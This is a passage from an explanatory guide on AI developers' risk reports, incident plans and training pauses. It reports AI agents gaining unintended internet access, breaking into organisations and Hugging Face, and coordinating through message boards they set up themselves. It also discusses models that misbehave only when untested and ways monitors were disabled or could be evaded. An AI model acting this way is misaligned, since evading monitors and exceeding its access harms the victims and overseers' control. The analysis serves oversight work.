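The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the equations are true by definition, so they can't lower the risk. They are still useful because they show which judgement each conclusion depends on. For instance, Anthropic relies on the judgements that known misalignment is fairly harmless and that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. If the second judgement is wrong, the company's conclusions have much less support.

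The division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is less helpful. As thezvi observes, a model could misbehave only when it believes that it isn't being tested, or that it has a lot to gain. Such a model would pass every test but misbehave when it mattered most, so it could be at least as dangerous as one that misbehaves everywhere.

The ratings in the two reports also cover slightly different threats. In February, Anthropic counted inadvertent sabotage by a model, including innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings, but its August definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes. The mixed-up data columns in scenario E's companion table would therefore count in February's assessment but not in August's.

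### Would anyone have noticed?

Much of the August argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the methods Anthropic uses to check and control them. If the models lack these capabilities, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

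A calculation with invented numbers shows how sensitive the conclusion is. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, Anthropic gives severe pervasive misalignment a 10% chance of existing. Suppose its checks would reveal such misalignment 95% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After the checks find nothing, the probability is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90} \approx 0.6\%$$

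If there is also a one-in-five chance that the models are good at hiding the problem, and the checks would then reveal it only 10% of the time, the chance of missing it rises from 5% to 22% ($0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.9$). The probability that the misalignment exists rises to about 2.4%, more than four times the earlier figure.

In about 82% of the remaining cases ($0.18 / 0.22$), the misaligned model is good at hiding, so safeguards that depend on noticing its behaviour would probably fail as well. Anthropic's claim that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment has the same problem. thezvi rejects the claim because such misalignment must already have escaped detection, and a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it doesn't know about. $u_i$ has to be conditional on what came before it, like each step of a criminal intrusion.

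Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would have to try many times to do serious harm, and that staff would catch at least one attempt. If monitors had an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, they would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100 ($1 - 0.95^{100}$). But they would probably catch none if all 100 took place somewhere without monitoring.

In a more direct test reported by METR (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned agent, and could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This supports Anthropic's claim for now, but the system's safety then depends heavily on being able to read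 how a model plans.

The claim also overlooks that a model doesn't need covert capabilities to get away with misbehaviour if nobody reads the logs. thezvi's example is the set of evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations. By his account, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check. In such cases, the chance of detection depends on how often staff review the logs, which Anthropic can measure much more easily than a model's hidden capabilities.

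### From "very low" to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to recent disclosures about how models behave in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

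A simpler reason for the higher rating is that Anthropic judges the risk from engineered misalignment to be "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. If the ratings mean the same thing throughout, the total couldn't be "very low", as thezvi notes.

The total also includes the unlisted pathways, which Anthropic considers a low risk because it thinks its list covers the important possibilities. In March, METR accepted a similar argument that sabotage risk is low overall if all eight pathways contribute little. thezvi disagrees because Anthropic thought of and prepared for those eight, so its success in dealing with them is little evidence about how it would handle a pathway it didn't think of.

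One candidate for a missing pathway is the spread of misaligned behaviour between copies of a model while people are using them. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that only Anthropic had explicitly discussed this possibility in a risk report, the one on Claude Mythos. Redwood Research expects the danger to grow as developers give models shared memory and more access to one another's work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found their own way to share messages, so such spread doesn't seem far-fetched.

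### The platforms nobody put on the list

The clearest evidence that Anthropic's lists were incomplete is in a different chapter, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with such weapons. It first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for use in training.

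The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, but many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even an amateur with bad intentions. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so staff had no record of suspicious conversations to review and no reason to look for one.

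When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real danger. This is probably right, unless Sonnet 5 missed a dangerous conversation among the millions it didn't flag.

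Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open. It now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its February rating for known kinds of weapon from "very low" to "low". The company also believes other such gaps are more likely than it had thought. In April 2026 it learned of another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks of the time they had access.

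This is scenario B on a much larger scale, and adversarial framing helps explain it. Anthropic's February chapter on known weapons discusses "universal jailbreaks" at length. These are prompts that reliably get a model past its safeguards. Someone working on jailbreaks imagines an opponent trying to beat a filter that is running, and can easily spend months strengthening it without asking where it is switched off.

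The invented developer's grid of products and safeguards would not have revealed this gap either, because its columns were the five products the company sells, and a rating platform isn't one of them. The team should give a column to every place where anyone can talk to a model, including contractors' platforms, test machines and internal tools. It should also test each cell by sending something the safeguard ought to block.

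### How other developers choose which risks to assess

The largest developers differ in how they choose which failures to rank. Anthropic picks a few catastrophes it considers especially important. It gave sabotage priority partly because the potential harm is close to that of the worst threats, and partly because working on it early would give the company experience with problems it expects to face later.

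Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a kind of capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, OpenAI can measure it, the danger is new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all these criteria. OpenAI put other areas, including a model's ability to undermine safeguards, on a secondary list for further research.

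In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind looks for the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then defines the minimum capabilities the model would need, which it calls critical capability levels. These cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs, the acceleration of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's approach to misalignment is more exploratory.

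The lists overlap a lot, but they differ on manipulation and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind includes manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its tracked categories in 2025. Both companies include cyberattacks, but Anthropic's risk reports don't treat them as a separate threat. thezvi finds this odd, and it is odder now that cybersecurity incidents have led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment.

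None of the invented developer's six scenarios would meet OpenAI's severity test. Even the upper end of scenario E's illustrative loss, $100 billion, falls short of "hundreds of billions". OpenAI designed its framework for catastrophes, so this isn't a fault. But a developer that treats such a framework as its complete list of failures will leave out a break-in at an outside company or a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

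Lists based on capability also miss other causes of failure. A threshold marks when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show whether those safeguards are running. Anthropic had already decided that its models needed biological classifiers when it failed to run them on the feedback platforms. Scenario A depends on a network connection as much as on the agent's hacking skill, and scenario D needs hardly any special capability, since an old and fairly weak model can still agree with everything a user says. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy also tends to exclude harms that build up slowly, such as overreliance.

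### Words or numbers

Anthropic's verbal ratings give a rough order but leave most of the threats tied. Errors in them are also hard to notice. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" where the body used "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). Neither phrase had a number attached, so a reader who saw only the summary could not have caught the mistake.

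It is also unclear how to multiply verbal ratings. Anthropic rates the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment "very low" and the fraction of harm not prevented "somewhat low", but does not rate the harm itself. If "very low" means 0.1%, the product is 30 times smaller than if it means 3%. METR and Anthropic could both agree to the phrase "very low but not negligible" even if their estimates differed by that much.

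It is reasonable to describe the likelihood of catastrophic sabotage in words. Nobody has a count of past cases to base a number on, and headlines might repeat a figure such as 0.4% as though somebody had measured it. But Anthropic has already given a number for the severity. In February it said it was prioritising forms of sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, half. If, for illustration, that likelihood is 4% without sabotage and 6% with it, and the chance of sabotage is 1%, then sabotage adds 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000, to the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Some people would call that very low and others would find it alarming, and a number would let them debate it.

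Numbers would have helped most with the August change, which Anthropic attributed to uncertainty. Under the rules for American intelligence analysts, the company would have kept the likelihood the same and lowered its stated confidence. Raising the likelihood can also be right when a very small probability rests on weak evidence, as it does in scenario E. But a reader can't tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic's central estimate moved, its range widened, or both. Anthropic could have shown this in one line by giving a central figure, a range and a separate statement of confidence.

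### Marking one's own work

Anthropic decides which threats to assess, gathers most of the evidence, picks the rating and loses money if it concludes that it shouldn't release a model. It also defines the thresholds. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to track the threat better, according to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may already give significant help but don't meet the new definition.

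The new definition might be better. Substituting for an expert is more specific than helping, and a company that could never relax a threshold would be reluctant to set a strict one, as thezvi acknowledges. He also argues that a company should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when it is about to reach the limit. That seems right, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has improved its definition or moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company's own staff may not be able to tell either.

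Some evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't simply give itself the best available rating. It disclosed the missing classifiers, corrected an old rating to a less favourable one and raised another that it could have defended leaving unchanged. thezvi, who was sceptical of the reports at first, now thinks they reveal a good deal that the company could have withheld. But readers learned about the feedback platforms because Anthropic chose to tell them, and they can't count the problems that a developer hasn't found or hasn't disclosed.

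Outside reviewers can help, although METR's reviews depend on the material that Anthropic agrees to share. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust did not request one for the August report. A better model may be METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of commenting on each company's assessment, though the companies still had to agree to take part.

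For the August report, Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review the misalignment chapter, with access to internal documents, code and Slack channels. The review took 24 minutes. The model first stated its conflict of interest, then judged the chapter candid and largely faithful. It also found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", and reported that senior people had argued for and against the decision to raise the rating. The review can't count as independent, because if Mythos 5 had the hidden aims that the chapter is about, it would have a reason to distort what it reported.

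The most useful criticism in Mythos 5's review is that Anthropic removed an entire incident from the public version of the report. Mythos 5 wrote that the incident was among the most informative about whether the company's models are aligned, and suggested publishing a more abstract account. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and published them, but the report still omits the incident, so outsiders can't check Mythos 5's assessment of it.

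## Preparing for the ranked scenarios

After sorting its six scenarios into two groups, the hypothetical developer writes a plan for each scenario. The plan covers how to prevent and detect the failure, what triggers a response, what to do in the first hour, who can stop the work, which outside parties to notify and under what conditions work can resume. A trigger is an observation that sets off a particular action. Staff should agree on triggers in advance, because during an incident they will be short of information and under pressure to deliver results on time.

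Here is the plan for scenario A, in which an agent in a supposedly isolated test reaches the internet and breaks into an outsider's server. The details are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Scenario A |
|---|---|
| Prevention | The contractor uses machines with no route to the internet. Before each test, one of the developer's own engineers tries to reach an outside address from inside the test network and records the result |
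| Detection | Equipment that the agent can't reach logs every outgoing connection, and the log goes to the developer as well as the contractor |
| Trigger | The test network connects, or tries to connect, to an address that isn't on a short approved list |
| First hour | Within 5 minutes, the on-call engineer cuts the network and freezes the agents without deleting anything. Within 30, she checks whether anything got out. Within 60, she phones the owner of any system the agent reached |
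| Authority to stop | The on-call engineer, named on a rota with a deputy, can stop the test without asking anyone |
| Outside parties | The owner of the affected system, the contractor, the hosting company, the police if the agent broke in, and any regulator whose rules apply |
| Conditions for resuming | Staff know the cause, someone who didn't make the fix has tried and failed to get around it, and the team has searched the logs of earlier tests for the same fault. The head of safety signs |

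The trigger is deliberately easy to check, since anyone can look up whether an address is on a list. A trigger such as "the agent behaves suspiciously" would start an argument about what counts as suspicious. The industry as a whole has lacked triggers that are this clear. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, found that companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

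OpenAI got an alarm in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, but its on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company has since changed its default. When an AI monitor alerts staff to agent activity that seems dangerous, they must now pause it unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than catching a new incident, because the company has already studied this one closely. But the new default seems right even if the monitor is mediocre, because staff now need a reason to let the activity continue.

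A short calculation gives a rough idea of how many false alarms a developer should accept. Let $c$ be the cost of a pause, $L$ the loss from the failure, and $f$ the fraction of that loss that a pause would prevent. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability $q$ that the alarm is real satisfies

$$q > \frac{c}{fL}$$

If an hour's pause costs $5,000 and would prevent half of a $5 million loss (illustrative figures), the engineer should stop the test as long as $q$ is above 0.2%, meaning that more than one alarm in 500 is real. But the formula doesn't account for the effect of repeated false alarms on the engineer, who will probably stop taking them seriously long before there have been 500, so a team whose trigger often gives false alarms should fix it quickly.

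She freezes the agents instead of cutting the power because the victim will need the logs. Earlier tests need searching because Anthropic's models had unintended internet access many times before anyone noticed. The developer can't list the victims in advance, so it needs logs good enough to show whom to call. By 23 October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

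The other five plans have the same parts. These are their triggers and first actions, again illustrative.

| Scenario | Trigger | First action |
|---|---|---|
| **B.** Missing safeguard | A test message that the crisis filter should catch gets through in any product | An engineer connects the filter, or takes the chat feature offline if that takes more than an hour |
| **C.** Criminal intrusion | Several accounts send pieces of what looks like one attack | Staff suspend the accounts, keep the records and try to warn the target |
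| **D.** Harmful agreement | A new version agrees with more of a fixed set of delusional statements than the old one, by a margin set in advance | The release manager keeps or restores the old version |
| **E.** Undermined research | Repeating an experiment without the model gives a different result | The head of safety suspends every release decision that relied on the model's experiments |
| **F.** Stolen weights | An unusually large transfer starts from a machine that holds the weights | Software blocks it at once, and security staff revoke the login behind it |

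F needs an automatic response because a thief could finish copying before anyone reads the alert. D hardly has a first hour because its harm builds up over many conversations, so most of its plan should go into testing before release and making it easy to go back to the previous version.

### What developers have to report

The law determines some of the outside parties on the list. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer that learns its model was involved in an incident must send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

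Under California's SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

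A developer would probably have to report Scenario A within five days under the EU code if the break-in counts as serious, but might not have to report it under California's SB 53. Nobody is injured, and the illustrative loss of $5 million is far below the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. A company that reported only what SB 53 covers could stay silent about an incident that other developers would badly want to know about. Neither set of deadlines would help the server's owner much, because the owner needs a phone call the same day.

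Some of this may become US federal law. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi describes it as essentially a national version of SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. The bill includes incident reporting and adds an emergency shutdown authority.

### Why the largest risk may not come first

The developer ranked scenarios C, E and F above A, B and D. In deciding how to spend its money, it should consider both this ranking and how much each dollar would reduce expected loss. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

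The team could spend $0.2 million on independent checks of the contractor's network and cut A's likelihood from 30% to 15%. A's expected loss would fall from $1.5 million to $0.75 million, a saving of $3.75 per dollar spent. The team could instead spend $2 million on protecting the model's weights and cut F's likelihood by 30%. F's expected loss would fall from $10 million to $7 million, a saving of $1.50 per dollar. The checks on A are the better first purchase because they save more per dollar, although F is the larger risk and protecting the weights would save more in total.

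A's advantage over F shrinks as more is spent on A. If a second $0.2 million halved A's likelihood again, it would save $0.375 million, or about $1.88 per dollar, which is still better than F. A third $0.2 million would save only $0.94 per dollar, so that money should go to F instead.

Comparing savings per dollar assumes that the team has a good use for any money left over. If it could do only one of the two projects and had to return the rest, F would be better because it saves $1 million more than it costs, while A saves only $0.55 million more. The comparison is also no more reliable than the estimates behind it. F would save as much per dollar as A if its expected loss were $25 million. That requires a likelihood of 5% instead of 2%, which is within the 1% to 10% range the team had already said it would defend. The checks on A are cheap enough that the team can pay for them while it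 debates F.

Most of A's $0.75 million is harm to other companies. The team included it because they had already agreed to count harm to anyone, though a finance manager might object.

### A reserved share for scenario E

The same method gives no useful answer for scenario E because the ranges are too wide. Suppose repeating the model's most important experiments without using the model would cost $0.5 million and cut E's expected loss by 20%. With the central estimates, the developer saves $1.6 million, or $3.20 per dollar spent. With the lower ends of the ranges it saves $5,000, about one cent per dollar, and with the upper ends it saves $2 billion, or $4,000 per dollar.

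Nobody can sensibly compare that with $3.75 for scenario A. In practice, the manager with a well-measured problem will win the argument because she can show what last year's money achieved. Scenario E then loses every budget round, even though nobody decided it was unimportant.

The developer can avoid this by reserving perhaps a fifth of its safety team's time, before it does the ranking, for poorly understood scenarios that could be catastrophic. The main reason is that the developer won't learn about E from experience as it does about B, because users complain about a missing filter, while a successfully sabotaged experiment looks like a good one. The team also uses some of the reserved time to narrow the estimate, which improves the next ranking.

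Anybody can claim the reserve by inventing a scenario with an enormous upper end, but a fixed share limits the damage. The team can also require each project either to work whatever the model's aims are, as repeating the experiments does, or to gather evidence about a step for which the team has none. If a year's work has done neither, the team should probably change the projects before it cuts the share.

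### Measures that help several scenarios

A developer that budgets for each scenario separately will undervalue measures that help a little with many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer pays $0.4 million for a few people to read a weekly sample of logs from agents and suspicious accounts, and that this cuts the expected loss from A by 20%, from C by 5% and from E by 10%.

| Scenario | Saving | Saving per dollar |
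|---|---|---|
| **A** | $0.30M | $0.75 |
| **C** | $0.75M | $1.88 |
| **E** | $0.80M | $2.00 |
| Together | $1.85M | $4.63 |

The log readers rank ahead of the network checks when the three scenarios are counted together, but not on any one scenario alone. If the team has already halved A, the total drops slightly, to $4.25 per dollar, because less of A is left to prevent.

Giving a named person the authority to stop work helps with all six scenarios and takes almost no effort. Sending test messages to every place where people can reach a model helps with scenarios B and C. The drawback of using one safeguard for several scenarios is that its failure weakens the plans for all of them. At Anthropic, a single setting turned off both blocking and logging on the feedback platforms. If a developer relied on log readers for three scenarios and the logs stopped, it would be less prepared for all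 three.

### Responding to a loss of control

Repeating experiments may catch sabotage early, but developers also need a plan for a model that is already acting outside anyone's control. Somani and colleagues recommend writing escalation protocols, rehearsing them regularly and preparing containment measures that are fast and flexible. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if the system gains control of many resources before anyone notices.

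Governments have also started preparing. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes an emergency response guide for generative AI services that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different preparations for accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental loss of control, many systems interact too fast for people to follow or start coordinating in ways nobody planned, though none of them is trying to escape. For this, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interruptions that people set up beforehand and can reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. In an adversarial loss of control, the system works against the response and adapts to it, so he recommends that people authorise one step at a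 time and move to more drastic steps if the earlier ones fail. He leaves the most drastic steps, such as shutting down power supplies, to governments.

He also separates containment, which stops the incident, from neutralisation, which removes its cause. If people lift the containment before removing the cause, the incident can happen again. Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents set up a new message board the day after the company restarted its tests.

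The division by cause is hard to apply early in an incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in a way nobody had planned, but many also knowingly broke rules, so nobody could have told on the first day which type of incident it was. A developer should use the circuit-breaker in either case, then treat the incident as adversarial until it has looked for anything the agents left behind. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework, although slow recognition was a large part of what went wrong at OpenAI.

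The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels that can help a developer decide how worried to be. They rise from isolated incidents (level 2) to consistent patterns across several uses (level 3), then to widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm (level 4), and finally to a basic failure of control that nobody can correct (level 5). The levels are based mostly on incidents in systems already in use. The invented developer would have to add its own tests, since scenario A happens before anyone outside the company has the agent. It would also have to assign an action to each level, because staff could otherwise agree that they had reached level 3 without responding to it.

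### If-then commitments

The triggers so far are all events, such as a stray connection. A developer can also agree to act when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, before it has done any harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, is an introduction to this idea. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". The developer also promises to delay release or development if the safeguards aren't ready.

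Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He calls this capability a tripwire. A company that commits to it has to do several things:

1. It defines the tripwire precisely, for instance as giving a person with no deep expertise a substantial chance of success.
2. It finds tests that are practical to run. The ideal experiment would have novices make a weapon with the model's help, so companies use easier tasks, and infer that a model which fails these is probably far from the tripwire.
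3. It acts when a model gets close, not when the model has clearly crossed the line, since tests can miss abilities that better prompting or extra tools would bring out.
4. It checks the safeguards by having a separate team try to defeat them.

People who disagree about the future can still agree on the commitment, because those who expect the capability next year also expect the safeguards next year, and those who think it will never arrive expect to do little more than run the tests. A commitment also gives the security team a date to work towards, which matters because, as Karnofsky points out, dangerous abilities could appear quickly while safeguards may take a long time to build.

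The invented developer could write an if-then commitment for scenario A: if the agent solves any of the ten hardest practice break-ins, the contractor must move its tests to machines with no network hardware before running another. Such a commitment wouldn't help much with scenario D, which hardly depends on capability. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit a few large catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He also accepts that today's tripwires may be the wrong ones, but replies that safeguards such as strong security for model weights help against many threats, including some nobody has thought of.

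Most importantly, he didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wanted regulation to follow. He suggested that, in the meantime, an escape clause should let a company drop its commitment if someone who ignored such rules was close to building a more capable model.

### What happened to the pause pledges

When Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing deployment and development as needed until its safeguards were ready. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

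The case for the change is reasonable. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if everyone slows down, but a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. If a less careful rival takes the lead, the pause may not make anybody safer. But the exception looks much wider than Karnofsky's escape clause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, the exception applies nearly all the time.

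It would have been natural to conclude that no company would pause. Then both Anthropic and OpenAI did, twice each.

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some frontier training | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some training | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | A research model's limited access to the internet |
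| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Anthropic |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety during its first pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. Both companies resumed after adding safeguards.

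OpenAI's second pause shows why the conditions for resuming matter. The company said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Nobody outside the company could have said when that condition was met. OpenAI restarted on 1 October, within a week of the announcement, and three weeks later explained what it had done. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

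This is a good test and quite close to the condition in the plan for scenario A that somebody must try and fail to get around the fix. It would have been more useful if OpenAI had published it before restarting. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

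Anthropic's November delay is the closest of the four to an if-then commitment. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that training the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that it is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights.

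Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Its chief executive, Amodei, recommends that the industry wait much longer, 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough. It also notes that an October filing for Anthropic's stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the commentary accepts that the company did postpone something. Its better objection is that the 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

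Competition did not prevent these four pauses, even though six weeks is a long delay in a race this close. But a published threshold doesn't seem to have triggered any of them. Three followed embarrassing incidents, and in the fourth the company raised its standard and then announced that it hadn't met it. Developers evidently will stop for days or weeks when their own leaders are worried. There is still no example of a developer stopping because a test result crossed a threshold set long before, when its leaders would rather have continued, which is the situation if-then commitments are meant for.

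### Rehearsing the plan

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which staff talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. It tests whether a plan works without taking much staff time. For scenario A, the invented developer needs six people for half a day, including the engineers who are actually on the rota.

A facilitator reads out events one at a time from a script the players haven't seen. The script starts at 2:10 on a Saturday morning, when an alarm goes off for a connection to an unknown address. The contractor doesn't answer the phone. A product manager messages to ask whether the test can finish first. Forty minutes in, an outside company posts on social media that somebody is inside its network. After each event, the players say exactly what they would do, whom they would call and what number they would dial.

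The team writes down its aims before the exercise, because people who have just spent a morning on one nearly always feel it was useful. These results are invented.

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut the network within 5 minutes | 22 minutes: the engineer looked for a manager first |
| Keep all the logs | Failed: the contractor's instructions were to restart the machine |
| Identify the server's owner within 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
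| Phone the owner within 60 minutes | Nobody phoned: three people each thought another would |

The team assigns each failure an owner and a deadline, then runs the exercise again with a different script. It should also carry out some of the steps for real. An engineer may believe she can cut the network and discover only when she tries that her account doesn't have permission.

Most published exercises on AI have concerned governments or whole industries. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour exercise on a security incident in an AI system, with more than 50 specialists from government and companies. The agency used this and a second exercise to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government can voluntarily share information about such incidents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports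 on four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants play senior national security officials and recommend an American response to a crisis.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story of very rapid AI progress, so its writers used them partly to work out what might happen next.

The largest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several years of AI development. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games that facilitators ran over four years. They found that races between players were destabilising, cybersecurity was critical, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Players often reached international agreements, but these were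 not always robust.

These findings suggest things to plan for, but they are poor evidence of how likely each one is. They are the facilitators' own observations of players responding to rules that the designers wrote. None of the exercises shows how long a particular company would take to stop a test, so a developer has to run its own to find out.

### Limiting harm and protecting the company

Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a possible backlash from the public and politicians after a catastrophe (reposted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

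OpenAI confirmed it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning includes imagining worst cases, but according to Axios its main focus is educating members of Congress quickly. The executives don't expect regulation to pass now and want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe.

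Planning for politics isn't necessarily cynical. Legislators who have to write rules during a week of alarm will probably write better ones if somebody has already explained the technology to them, and some of the ideas being discussed, such as a required kill switch, raise hard technical questions. The Axios story relied largely on unnamed insiders and focused on the politics, so the companies may be doing more practical preparation than it describes.

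However, briefing Congress doesn't restore the water supply. A developer can sort its preparations by asking who would benefit if they worked perfectly. A phone number for the utility's control room, an engineer who can shut down the agents, and a record of what the agents changed would help the people without water. Draft statements, a list of friendly legislators and advice from lawyers would help the company. A company can reasonably have both kinds, but it should count only the first when it tells a regulator how well prepared it is.

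The two can also conflict within the first hour. In scenario A, the on-call engineer is supposed to phone the owner of the server, who may be able to save his data if he hears quickly. The company's lawyers would understandably prefer to wait until they know what happened and have agreed on the wording. The developer should work out with the lawyers beforehand a plan that lets the engineer call while they are still drafting.

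## Checking scenario forecasts against events

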